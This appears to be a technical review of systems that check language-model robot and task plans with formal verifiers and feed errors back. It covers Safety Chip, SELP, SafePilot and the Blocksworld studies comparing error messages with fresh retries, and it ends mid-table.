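| walk to the bedside table | permits | 3 | 1 |
| grab the book | permits | 3 | 1 |
| walk to the bookshelf | blocks: fourth crossing | 3 | 1 |

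After the first walk, the robot needs three more crossings to deliver the book but has only two left. The monitor flags the attempt to grab the book and, much later, the final walk. The first explanation is correct and the model follows it, but by then no sequence of permitted actions can deliver the book.

As in the lab example, checking for a path to acceptance does not reveal the dead end. A robot that stays by the bedside table forever breaks neither rule, so the monitor would even let the model declare the task done there. Adding "the book is eventually on the shelf" to the formula would prevent that, but the monitor would still allow the first walk because the formula contains no map.

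The objection is right in principle, but how much it matters in practice is less clear. Yang and colleagues made sure the robot could complete every VirtualHome task under the rules, but that only guarantees a route from the starting state. The 98% success rate suggests dead ends were rare in their tasks, but I expect more of them in tasks where actions are irreversible or supplies are limited.

### Combining the automaton with a world model

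The automaton can catch these dead ends if the monitor combines it with a world model. Let s be a state of the world and q a state of the automaton. The monitor starts with the pairs that count as finished and works backwards:

- W₀ contains every pair (s, q) in which s meets the goal and q is accepting.
- Wᵢ₊₁ contains everything in Wᵢ, plus every pair from which a single action leads into Wᵢ.

There are finitely many pairs, so the sets eventually stop growing. The final set, W, contains exactly the pairs from which the robot can still finish the task without breaking a rule. The monitor permits an action only if it leads to a pair in W.

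In the hallway example there are 12 world states: two sides of the hallway, the machine on or off, and the book on the table, in the gripper or on the shelf. The automaton has eight unbroken states, for zero to three crossings and for whether the machine has been on yet. That makes at most 96 pairs, which a computer can search instantly. The first walk to the bedside table leaves W, so the monitor blocks it while the robot can still do something about it. If the starting pair is itself outside W, the task is infeasible, and the system can stop before calling the language model at all. (Staying inside W keeps the goal reachable but doesn't force progress, so a robot that walks in circles on its own side of the hallway would still need a step limit.)

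The number of possible world states rises steeply with the number of objects. If each of the 105 objects in an average Mobile Manipulation environment had one true-or-false property, there would be 2¹⁰⁵ states, or about 4 × 10³¹. Someone also has to describe what every action does, and if an action can have several outcomes, the monitor has to allow for the bad ones.

One way to reduce computation is to leave most of the world out of the model. *LogicGuard* (2025) starts with the variables that matter for the goal and the safety rules, adds others after watching exploratory runs, and treats planning as a shortest-path problem in the smaller graph. This works as long as the variables it leaves out don't matter. *SanDRA* (2025), a system for automated driving, looks only a short time ahead. A language model ranks possible manoeuvres, a program computes which states the car could reach under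 the traffic rules, and the car carries out a fail-safe plan if no manoeuvre passes.

A more basic problem with the full search is that it already produces a plan. As the monitor works backwards from the goal, it can record which action leads from each pair towards the goal. If the search is computationally feasible, the robot doesn't need the language model to find a valid plan, though the model may still help interpret the instruction or choose the most sensible of several valid plans.

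### SELP: masking during decoding

*SELP*, a paper by Wu, Xiong and colleagues accepted for ICRA 2025, uses constrained decoding, which changes the model's probabilities directly instead of using an error message. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text and drawing one. In the paper's example, after the word "Goto" the model gives landmark A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. The automaton shows that going to A now would make the formula impossible to satisfy, so the program sets A's probability to zero and divides the others by the remaining 0.25. B rises to 0.76 and D to 0.16, and the model draws again.

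This method rules out a blocked action at that step, whereas a re-prompted model can repeat it. This is much closer to how a CEGIS solver eliminates candidates. However, the method requires access to the model's probabilities and doesn't give the model any explanation of why its first choice was wrong.

The formula in SELP includes the task as well as the rules, so SELP can detect some dead ends early. In one example, a drone has to visit seven rooms, including the green, purple and blue ones. One rule allows it to visit purple or blue after green, but not both. GPT-4's plan sent the drone to green before purple or blue. An automaton for the rule alone would allow that, and would reject only the later move to the second of those two rooms. With the task in the formula, no accepting path remains after the visit to green, so SELP can block that visit. SELP's own plan sent the drone to purple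 first. This check needs no map because the drone has a command for going directly to any room.

Wu and colleagues compared SELP with Safety Chip, which uses re-prompting, on 500 drone-navigation tasks and 500 tasks in which a robot arm sorts blocks into boxes. Each task had one to five rules and a limit of 300 seconds, or 30 rounds of prompting for GPT-4. "Safe" has a stricter meaning in this table, since the plan must satisfy the whole specification, including the task.

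| Planner | Drone: safe | Drone: planning time | Blocks: safe | Blocks: planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 37.6% | 2.2 s | 30.8% | 4.1 s |
| Safety Chip with GPT-4 | 84.4% | 28.1 s | 73.2% | 52.3 s |
| Brute-force search, no language model | 84.6% | 140.7 s | 74.0% | 138.5 s |
| SELP without fine-tuning | 77.8% | 10.1 s | 81.4% | 11.9 s |
| SELP without masking | 80.8% | 2.9 s | 69.6% | 3.5 s |
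| SELP | 95.2% | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 7.6 s |

The brute-force search looks for plans that satisfy the formula, and Wu and colleagues attribute its lower safety rate to time-outs. A reachability check would probably take less time than this search. The drone automata averaged 354 states and about 21,000 transitions, so a program that visited each state once would finish quickly. The search may have spent most of its time listing whole plans or building the automata.

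SELP clearly did better than Safety Chip overall, but masking was only part of the difference. SELP's planner was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which Wu and colleagues had fine-tuned on about 37,000 example plans for the drone and 29,000 for the blocks. Safety Chip used the much larger GPT-4. Without fine-tuning, masking gave a lower safety rate than Safety Chip on the drone tasks and a higher one on the blocks. Wu and colleagues did not compare masking and re-prompting with the same model and formulas, which a fair test would require.

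## SafePilot: rejecting the whole plan and asking for a new one

Unlike Safety Chip and SELP, Xu and colleagues' system, SafePilot, doesn't commit to any step until the verifier has accepted a complete plan. If a plan fails at step 9, the model rewrites all the steps and may change step 2. The model can therefore replace a permitted step that led to a dead end, although the verifier doesn't detect dead ends and the next plan may repeat the same one.

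### From the task to a verdict

The user describes the task in a format close to PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, but can leave the rules and the descriptions of the actions in English. As in Safety Chip, a language model translates the rules into formulas and an expert reviews them. The model rewrites any formula the expert rejects. The expert only has to review the formulas once for each set of rules, because they stay the same however many plans the model generates.

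Two programs then check the plan. Z3, the solver from Jha and colleagues' loop, checks rules in first-order logic, which can state that something is true of all objects or of at least one. For example, a robot arm may put a block on c only if c is clear, a condition written as `¬∃x on(x, c)` ("no x is on c"). Spot checks LTL rules about the order of events. Its *Code Examples* include LTL with finite semantics, which suits a plan with a last step. Xu and colleagues use both because LTL is poorly suited to conditions such as the distance to an obstacle, while first-order rules alone don't cover the order of events.

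The first prompt contains background, the permitted actions, one solved example and the new problem. After a rejection, the next prompt contains the plan up to the failing step, the words "is invalid" and the rule the plan broke. The model answers with a complete new plan. If no plan passes within the allowed rounds, SafePilot reports a failure.

### A route that misses a city

The first published repair concerns a driver on a small map. Two-way roads join A–B, A–E, E–D, B–C, B–F and F–G. The driver starts in A and has to reach F and G, but must have been to C and D before going to G. The formula for this rule is

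`G(¬g U (c ∧ d))`

where c, d and g mean that the driver has *already* reached C, D or G. That word matters. If c and d meant that the driver is in C or D right now, they could never both be true, and no route would satisfy the formula.

Here are the model's two routes, with the automaton states that the lab example used:

| Move | First route | Automaton | Second route | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
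| 0 | A | waiting | A | waiting |
| 1 | B | waiting | B | waiting |
| 2 | C | waiting | C | waiting |
| 3 | B | waiting | B | waiting |
| 4 | F | waiting | A | waiting |
| 5 | G | broken | E | waiting |
| 6 | | | D | cleared |
| 7 | | | E | cleared |
| 8 | | | A | cleared |
| 9 | | | B | cleared |
| 10 | | | F | cleared |
| 11 | | | G | cleared |

The flagged step is the arrival in G on move 5, when the driver has been to C but not to D. The feedback listed all five moves and quoted the rule, but the model had to work out which city was missing. Its second route leaves the first after move 3, reaches D on move 6, returns to B and finishes as before. Every move follows a road, and the driver visits both C and D before reaching G. The model had to rewrite the whole plan, but it kept all five original moves and added six new ones in the middle.

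The repair deals with the cause, but the example isn't a hard test of whole-plan regeneration because the map has no dead ends. A monitor like Safety Chip's would block the driver's move from F to G, but he could then turn back, visit D and reach G after 13 moves in total. SafePilot's route takes 11 moves. The shortest valid route, which goes to D first, takes 9, but the verifier does not check length.

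*Assuring LLM-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2024 poster by Xu, Liu and colleagues, shows three successive routes from GPT-4 in an earlier run on the same map. The first included a move from B to F while the driver was in C. The feedback was the first three moves and "is invalid", and GPT-4 inserted the missing move from C back to B. This corrected the flagged error, but the route still left out D. The next feedback, at least as the poster prints it, was again just the route and "is invalid", without the rule it broke. GPT-4 then produced the same 11-move route as in the 2026 paper.

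In that run, the model first corrected only the flagged step, then corrected the cause in the next round. It made the second correction without being reminded of the rule, which was in the original prompt. The explanation in the 2026 feedback may therefore have been unnecessary for this problem.

### Six blocks and several mistakes

The second published repair uses the same six-block problem as Jha and colleagues' example. The blocks start in the stacks b6–b1–b4, b3–b2 and b5 (bottom block first), and the goal is to have b1 on b2, b5 on b3 and b6 on b4. The arm can hold one block at a time and can only move a block with nothing on top.

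The model's first plan had seven steps:

| Step | Action | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick up b5 | none |
| 2 | stack b5 on b3 | b2 is on b3 |
| 3 | unstack b1 from b6 | b4 is on b1 |
| 4 | pick up b6 | the arm would still be holding b1 |
| 5 | stack b6 on b4 | none, if the arm had b6 |
| 6 | unstack b2 from b3 | none, if the arm were empty |
| 7 | stack b2 on b1 | wrong way round: the goal is b1 on b2 |

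Z3's report covered only step 2. The next prompt listed the first two steps and stated that step 2 violated a precondition of stacking, but it did not identify the precondition or mention b2. If the arm had skipped step 2, it would have held b5 to the end, and none of the later steps would have been possible.

A model that fixed one reported fault at a time would need five rounds here. It would first move b2 out of the way, then b4, and then add a step to put b1 down. After that, step 6 would fail because b2 would already be on the table. With that corrected, every step would be possible, but the final check would find b2 on b1. The model needed only one round, since its second plan avoids all of these faults:

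| Steps | What the arm does | Stacks afterwards, bottom block first |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | b6–b1–b4, b3–b2, b5 |
| 1–2 | moves b4 to the table | b6–b1, b3–b2, b4, b5 |
| 3–4 | moves b1 to the table | b3–b2, b1, b4, b5, b6 |
| 5–6 | stacks b6 on b4 | b4–b6, b3–b2, b1, b5 |
| 7–8 | moves b2 to the table | b4–b6, b1, b2, b3, b5 |
| 9–10 | stacks b5 on b3 | b4–b6, b3–b5, b1, b2 |
| 11–12 | stacks b1 on b2 | b4–b6, b3–b5, b2–b1 |

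The arm only ever moves a block from the top of a stack, and each block it stacks on is clear at the time. The last row meets all three conditions of the goal. (Ten steps would be enough, if the arm moved b2 to the table first and later put b1 straight onto it.)

It is less clear that the report on step 2 produced this plan. Any Blocksworld problem can be solved by putting every block that is in the way on the table, then building the towers from the bottom up. The 12-step plan uses these moves in a slightly different order, so a model might also have written it by trying again without the report. SafePilot's *Examples*, part of the tool's documentation, presents the same Blocksworld problem with a different faulty first plan. The feedback there lists the first two steps without giving a reason. The documentation gives the same 12-step plan as the correct result, but not the number of rounds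 it took.

Both repairs in the paper succeeded in one round, but Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the method. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often the model corrects the cause of a violation.

### Splitting a task that is too hard

The drawback of rewriting the whole plan is that every step has to be right in the same attempt. As a rough estimate, suppose each step is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and feedback doesn't help. A 12-step plan is then valid with probability 0.9¹², or 28%, and a 48-step plan with probability 0.9⁴⁸, or 0.6%. In 20 attempts, the model would have about a 12% chance of producing a valid 48-step plan. With 20 attempts at each of four separate 12-step plans, it would get all four right more than 99% of the time.

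SafePilot decides whether to split a task before the repair loop starts. It averages the probabilities that the language model gives to the words, or parts of words, in its output, and splits the task if the average is below a threshold set by the user. This is a doubtful measure of difficulty because much of a Blocksworld plan consists of step numbers and words like "stack", which are easy to predict. The average may therefore stay high even if the model gives a very low probability to its choice of the one block that matters.

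To split the task, the system breaks the goal into its conditions. The six-block goal would become three sub-goals. The actions and the world stay as they were. When all the conditions must hold, the procedure is as follows:

1. Ask for a plan that reaches the current sub-goal from the current state.
2. If this succeeds, save the starting point, add the new steps to the overall plan and go on to the next sub-goal.
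3. If it fails, add one to a counter for this state and sub-goal, and try again.
4. When the counter reaches its limit, return to the last saved starting point and plan the previous sub-goal again. If there is no saved starting point, report failure.

The last step is backtracking, which helps because two plans for the same sub-goal can leave the world in different states, and the next sub-goal may be easier to reach from one state than from the other.

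Xu and colleagues didn't need to split the six-block problem, but it shows how splitting can go wrong. The quickest way to get b1 onto b2 is to move b4 to the table and put b1 directly on b2. But b2 is still on b3, so the arm has to take b1 off again to make room for b5. The short plans are individually valid but fail when combined. If the system had to keep b1 on b2, the second sub-goal would be impossible from this state. Backtracking could then lead to a plan that moves b2 to the table first, after which the other two sub-goals take two steps each.

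When sub-goals interfere with one another, SafePilot gives the model the short plans as worked examples and asks for one plan for the whole task. It does the same when it has joined plans that seemed independent and the verifier rejects the result. For these tasks, the model still has to get a complete plan right in one attempt, though with more relevant examples in the prompt.

The backtracking procedure, as printed in the paper, can run forever. Suppose the model always solves the first sub-goal in the same way, and the second can't be reached from the resulting state. After the second sub-goal hits its retry limit, the system goes back, solves the first again and arrives in the same state. The second sub-goal's counter is still at its limit, so the system goes back again. The first sub-goal's counter never rises because planning for it always succeeds. Xu and colleagues mention a user-defined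 limit on retries, so the software may stop anyway. Limiting how many times the system can go back would fix the problem.

Other systems split tasks later. In *ADaPT* (2023), the model tries a task directly, and a planner splits it only if that attempt fails. In tests on household tasks in a text simulation, online shopping and a crafting game, success rates rose when the system could split a task once, and rose again when it could also split the parts. *ReCAP* (2025) has the model write an ordered list of sub-tasks, attempt only the first and then revise the rest based on the result. Both systems act as they go, so revising the plan can't undo an action already taken, whereas SafePilot does all its backtracking before the robot moves.

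### The experiments

Xu and colleagues tested SafePilot on 50 random Blocksworld problems, ten each with 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 blocks, and 50 random navigation problems, ten each with 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 cities. They used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo for Blocksworld and GPT-4o for navigation. In the Blocksworld tests, the loop had a limit of 20 rounds, and the system could fail three times on a sub-goal before it backtracked. A real robot arm also carried out a verified Blocksworld plan.

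They compared four versions:

- a single attempt, with no loop
- a loop in which the model learns only that its plan is invalid
- a loop that also gives the failing step and the violated rule, but never splits the task
- the full system

The paper presents the results as bar charts, without counts in the text. On Blocksworld, the full system produced the most valid plans, followed by the loop with explanations, the loop with rejections alone and the single attempt. With many blocks, a single attempt almost never worked. The full system also did best on navigation. GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo.

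The comparison between the two loops is the most useful because both allow the same number of attempts and differ in the feedback. It suggests that including the step and the rule in the feedback helps. The gap between the loop and a single attempt is harder to interpret because the loop gets more attempts and the paper doesn't compare it with fresh retries.

The advantage of splitting has a similar problem, because some of it may come from extra calls to the model and not from the smaller tasks. The plain loop gets 20 rounds for the whole task, but with splitting, each sub-goal can use 20 rounds up to three times before the system backtracks. A goal with three conditions could take around 180 calls, and a tower of 13 blocks, which has 12 conditions, around 720.

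Even the full system found noticeably fewer plans as the number of blocks grew. Xu and colleagues attribute this to how the system splits tasks, which keeps each sub-goal simple but still requires the model to track every block on the table. The charts show the general decline but not its exact shape, because each bar covers only ten problems. If a version solved seven out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

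### Raising the number of rounds

Xu and colleagues also ran the full system with GPT-4o on 50 Blocksworld problems with limits of 10, 20 and 30 rounds. Higher limits produced more valid plans, especially for problems with many blocks.

The direction of this result is expected, because the loop stops at the first plan the verifier accepts, so extra rounds can raise the number of tasks solved but not lower it. This holds only if the verifier is exact. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) studied loops whose verifiers make mistakes and may send a correct answer back for repair. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, five fixed rounds of repair reduced the share of correct answers from 73% to 10%, even with a fairly accurate verifier.

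More surprisingly, rounds beyond the tenth still helped. In software engineering, *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of each of ten repair rounds in several existing tools, using Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The first three or four rounds brought most of the gains, and the improvement fell to almost nothing shortly after rounds five to seven. The division was even sharper in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026), where GPT-4o, limited to four attempts, solved 83% of its tasks in one or two and used all four on 16%.

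One likely reason for the difference is that SafePilot's feedback covers only the first fault. A model that fixed one fault per round would have needed five rounds to repair the seven-step plan above, and a plan for 13 blocks can contain many more faults. The infrastructure experiment shows a slight sign of the same effect. Its programs had to pass a validation check, a planning check and a policy check. Repair cut validation failures from 27 to 8 and planning failures from 19 to 7, but policy failures rose from 9 to 14, presumably because more programs reached that check.

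The content of the first prompt also affects how much the early rounds achieve. Kiecker and colleagues ran one code-generation tool with and without the tests in its initial prompt. The first repair raised the completion rate by 4.6% in relative terms when the prompt included the tests, and by 871% when it didn't. A large gain from feedback can therefore come from giving the model requirements that the first prompt left out. SafePilot's model has the rules from the start, whereas Safety Chip's planner learns them by being blocked, so the gains from feedback in the two systems aren't directly comparable.

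### Newer models on the same puzzle

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo were already old when the SafePilot paper appeared in March 2026, and language models have become much better at Blocksworld since those two were released. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) used Blocksworld problems with 5 to 477 blocks. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have matched LAMA, a strong conventional planner, on standard benchmarks. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in a deliberately complex Blocksworld set, taking about 102 seconds on each.

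A model of that strength would probably solve most of SafePilot's 13-block problems on the first attempt, leaving the loop little to repair. Explanations may also improve less on bare rejections when the model can find the fault by itself. Testing either point would require problems that current models still fail often enough to need several rounds.

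## Blocksworld experiments on whether the model uses the error message

In SafePilot's charts, a detailed error message appears to help more than a bare rejection, but Xu and colleagues never tried asking the original question again. Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, most of them at Arizona State University, had already made that comparison in the last of three studies from 2023 and 2024. They concluded that the message contributes little and that most of the gain comes from letting the model guess many times while a verifier discards the wrong guesses. All three studies ran the loop with GPT-4 as it was in 2023, so the success rates are now mainly of historical interest.

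### What the validator reports

The planning experiments used VAL, a program that checks plans written in PDDL, as the verifier. VAL applies the actions in order from the initial state, checking each action's preconditions and, at the end, the goal. If an action is impossible, the message to the model gives the step number, the action and the unmet precondition. If every action is possible but the plan doesn't reach the goal, the message lists the unmet goals. The tasks have no temporal rules, so a plan can fail only in these two ways.

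Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, print an example in which four blocks start in one stack: blue, orange, red and yellow, from the bottom up. The goal is to have yellow on blue and red on yellow. GPT-4's first four plans all failed:

| Plan | Flagged step | Unmet precondition | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1: unstack red from orange | red is clear | the plan did not move yellow off red first |
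| 2 | 7: pick up red | red is clear | step 6 put orange on red |
| 3 | 7: unstack red from orange | red is clear, red is on orange | step 6 put orange on red |
| 4 | 9: pick up yellow | yellow is clear | step 8 put red on yellow |

After the second rejection, GPT-4 changed only the flagged step. It replaced "pick up" with "unstack" but left the orange block on top of the red one, so the step had two unmet preconditions instead of one. After the third rejection, it changed step 6 to put orange on the table, which removed the cause of the error. The fourth plan would have worked if yellow had gone onto blue before red went onto yellow. Instead, GPT-4 put a block on yellow and then tried to pick yellow up at least twice more.

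To measure how often such repairs succeed, Valmeekam and colleagues used three domains. Besides Blocksworld, there was Logistics, in which trucks and planes deliver packages, and Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with misleading names. "Pick up" becomes "attack", for example, and "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony". A conventional planner finds the two versions equally easy. From each domain, the researchers took 50 tasks that GPT-4 had failed on its first attempt, and allowed 15 rounds of feedback at temperature zero:

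| Domain | Solved on the first attempt | Repaired, out of 50 failures | Mean rounds per successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 206 of 600 (34%) | 41 (82%) | 3.68 |
| Logistics | 28 of 200 (14%) | 35 (70%) | 3.31 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 26 of 600 (4%) | 5 (10%) | 7.0 |

If the 50 tasks were typical failures, the loop would raise the overall success rate in Blocksworld to 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.82, or about 88%. The same calculation gives 74% for Logistics and 14% for Mystery Blocksworld. However, the experiment didn't test fresh retries, so it can't separate the effect of the messages from the effect of 15 more attempts.

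### Correcting the wrong step

The paper's Logistics example shows how a model can follow each error message and still miss the cause of the error. A plane and two packages are in city 1, and both packages must go to city 0. GPT-4's first plan flew the empty plane to city 0 and tried to load the packages there. It had probably copied the flight from the worked example in the prompt, where a package was waiting in city 0.

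| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | VAL's objection to step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fly to city 0 | load package 0 in city 0 | the package is not there |
| 2 | fly to city 0 | load package 0 in city 1 | the plane is not there |
| 3 | fly to city 0 | load package 0 in city 0 | the package is not there |
| 4 | fly to city 0 | load package 1 in city 0 | the package is not there |
| 5 | fly to city 0 | load package 1 in city 1 | the plane is not there |
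| 6 | load package 0 in city 1 | load package 1 in city 1 | none, plan accepted |

The third plan was identical to the first, which VAL had already rejected. VAL flagged step 2 five times, but step 1 caused the error. The model eventually moved the flight to after the loading, although no message had mentioned the flight.

In the Mystery Blocksworld example, GPT-4 never repaired its plan. In ordinary Blocksworld terms, a starts on b, d starts on c, and the goal is to have c on a. The sixth plan put a on the table and b on a, then moved d to the table and tried to put c on a. VAL flagged the last step because a was no longer clear. Deleting the first four steps would have left a valid plan. GPT-4 instead answered that the goal was impossible, and it repeated this for the remaining nine rounds while VAL kept reporting the unmet goal. A feasibility check would have immediately shown that the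 goal was achievable.

These are single examples from an appendix, so they don't show how common either pattern was. (The Mystery prompt also contained an error, since it described one action as making the same fact both true and false. The error doesn't affect the four-step solution.)

### Three levels of detail

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, varied the amount of information in the message. They again used GPT-4 at temperature zero, with a limit of 15, on new Blocksworld tasks:

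| Feedback | Solved | Average rounds, counting the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt only | 40 of 100 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Bare rejection | 37 of 50 (74%) | 5.38 |
| First error | 43 of 50 (86%) | 4.18 |
| All errors | 43 of 50 (86%) | 4.42 |

They concluded that detail made little difference as long as the verdict was correct and the model had enough attempts. The data are too few to support this. The gap between a bare rejection and the first error is 12 percentage points, with a standard error of

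√(0.74 × 0.26 / 50 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 50) ≈ 0.079.

The 95% confidence interval is therefore 12 ± 15.5 points, or about −3.5 to 27.5. The detailed message may have had no effect, or it may have prevented most of the failures that remained after bare rejections. The experiment would have needed about 170 tasks per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12 points.

If both conditions used the same 50 tasks, a task-by-task comparison could have been more precise. The detailed message led to six more solutions overall. If it gained six tasks and lost none, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If it gained ten and lost four, the figure would be about 18%. The paper gives only the totals, which fit either case.

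The averages in the last column are lower for detailed messages, but this is also inconclusive because the paper doesn't state whether the averages include failed runs. If they do, and each failure counts as 15 rounds, then the 13 failures after bare rejections account for 195 of the 269 rounds. The 37 successes would then average 2.0 rounds, compared with 2.4 when the message included the first error. The lower overall average would therefore reflect fewer failures, not faster repairs.

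### Asking the same question again

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) made the comparison with fresh retries in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*. They used 100 tasks in each of four domains: Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld, Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24) and graph colouring (giving connected points different colours). An exact program checked the answers in every domain.

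With feedback, GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds, and each prompt contained all the earlier answers and messages. With fresh retries, the model received the original question up to 15 or 25 times, at temperature 1 so that the answers varied, until the verifier accepted one. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| Domain | One attempt | Bare rejection | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
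|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | not tested | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

In every domain except Blocksworld, the level of detail made no clear difference and 25 fresh attempts did best. Comparing 25 fresh attempts with 15 rounds of feedback may look unfair, but fresh attempts are cheaper. If the question has length P and each answer with its message adds L, the prompts for k attempts with feedback have a total length of

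kP + L × k(k − 1)/2.

For 15 attempts, the history alone adds 105L. Fresh attempts need only kP, so the same money buys more of them.

Stechly and colleagues describe the model as mainly an "idea generator" whose output the verifier filters. The verifier has to be reliable, because when GPT-4 checked its own graph colourings, its success rate fell to 2%, from 16% for a single attempt. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings.

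An experiment in the first study also supports this reading. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a conventional planner that repairs a flawed plan by searching for small changes. In Blocksworld, LPG averaged 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. Every finished plan was valid. GPT-4's faulty plans were therefore useful starting points, even though GPT-4 often struggled to repair them. In Mystery Blocksworld, they saved no steps compared with an empty plan.

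### The exception in Blocksworld

In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld experiments, GPT-4 solved 87% of the tasks when it was given the first error and 60% when it was told only that its plan was wrong, a gap of 27 ± 12 points. This contradicts their statement that there was very little difference between the three levels of feedback. Reporting the first error also beat 15 fresh attempts by 19 ± 11 points and 25 fresh attempts by 15 ± 11. If all conditions used the same 100 tasks, GPT-4 solved at least 15 tasks with the error message that it did not solve in 25 fresh attempts.

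More retries would not have closed this gap quickly, since the last ten attempts solved only four more tasks. Gains slow in this way when tasks differ widely in difficulty. Sampling and filtering explain most of the gain in the other three domains and perhaps more than half of it in Blocksworld, where 15 fresh attempts raised the success rate by 28 points and first-error feedback raised it by 47.

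The abstract of the 2024 version claims that the content of the criticism doesn't matter. In the version published at the ICLR conference under the same title, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) drop that claim from the abstract and describe the results better, writing that re-prompting with a sound verifier keeps "most of the benefits" of more elaborate systems.

One possible explanation for the difference between domains is that GPT-4 could act on a message about blocks more easily. "The red block is clear" suggests moving whatever is on top of it, while "province object a" doesn't suggest any particular action. The messages did contain information that GPT-4 could not reliably work out. When the researchers gave it 100 Blocksworld plans with an impossible step, it correctly identified the first such step and its unmet preconditions in only 8, compared with 24 of 100 in Mystery Blocksworld.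 VAL supplied this information in both domains, but it clearly improved the results only in Blocksworld.

### How far the conclusion extends

All the experiments with feedback used GPT-4, which answered without the long internal reasoning that newer models can do first. A newer model may make better use of an error message, or it may find the error without help. These possibilities don't affect the findings about whether GPT-4 used the messages, but they mean the findings may not hold for newer models.

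Temperature may also confound the comparison with fresh retries. The retries ran at temperature 1, but the third study doesn't report the temperature of the feedback runs, and the two earlier studies used zero. If the feedback runs also used zero, the retries lacked feedback but had the advantage of more varied answers. The Logistics example, in which GPT-4 repeated a rejected plan exactly, suggests that variety could matter a lot.

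Even with 100 tasks per condition, the difference between two success rates near 37% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The results for Game of 24 and graph colouring therefore rule out a large benefit from detailed messages but not a moderate one.

Robot tasks with safety rules can also contain dead ends, where a message about the cause might help more. Neither version of Blocksworld has dead ends, because the arm can undo every move. Game of 24 and graph colouring don't involve sequences of actions.

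The messages themselves were also limited. VAL reported the precondition that failed but not the earlier step that had made it false. A program could often add this by scanning backwards through the plan:

| Example | Unmet precondition | Last step that made it false |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plan 2 | red is clear | 6: stack orange on red |
| Blocksworld, plan 4 | yellow is clear | 8: stack red on yellow |
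| Logistics, plan 2 | the plane is in city 1 | 1: fly to city 0 |
| Mystery Blocksworld, plan 6, in block terms | a is clear | 4: stack b on a |

The scan finds the cause in all four cases. The scan wouldn't work for the first Logistics plan, because the package had never been in city 0 and no step had made that condition false. Reporting all errors doesn't replace the scan, because it gives the model more failed preconditions without connecting them to earlier choices. None of the three studies tested messages with this causal link, so their conclusion doesn't apply to such messages.

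Overturning the idea-generator reading would require comparing detailed messages, bare rejections and fresh retries with the same model, tasks and temperature. Detailed messages would have to do clearly better in several domains, including when fresh retries get the same token budget. Some comparisons from 2026 do find that the content matters. Another useful control would be a false message, such as an error from a different plan. If the false message helped as much as the true one, the model would not be using the content.

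The most informative tasks would be those that the model almost never solves unaided. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts will succeed only about 14% of the time. If detailed error messages raised that 14% to 60%, filtering alone could not explain the gain.

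## Comparisons from 2026 of what the feedback should contain

Four studies from 2026 vary the feedback, as the Blocksworld experiments did, but with other models and tasks. None uses a physical robot, and only two use simulated ones. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to plan missions for vehicles, drones and robot arms. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write navigation rules for a robot on a grid.

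The other two use the same kind of loop for other tasks. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) asked a model questions about a dialysis machine. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had models play text adventures.

| Study | Models | Limit | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Eiers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 attempts per question | first prompt, answer format, verifier |
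| Ray and Goyal | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 attempts per game | games, instructions, verifier |
| Dai and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5, Qwen3.7-Plus | 3 planning cycles per mission | missions, verifier, cycle limits |
| Arya and colleagues | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 56 attempts per set of random training maps | attempt limits, method of choosing the final rules |

### When the counterexample contains the answer

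Hall and Eiers had Claude translate 64 written safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine into logic and then answer 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given state. In one question, the dialysing fluid has reached 43°C during the initiation phase, so the machine must disconnect the dialyser from the fluid, switch to bypass mode and sound an alarm.

The model answers by marking each relevant action true or false. Z3 then looks for a state of the machine that fits the question and satisfies every requirement but contradicts the answer. If it finds one, the loop rejects the answer, and that state is the counterexample. (A correct answer is therefore one that agrees with Claude's own translation of the requirements.)

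The four versions of the loop differed only in what the model learned after a rejection. The counts below follow from the paper's percentages:

| Feedback | Correct at first | Correct after up to five repairs |
|---|---|---|
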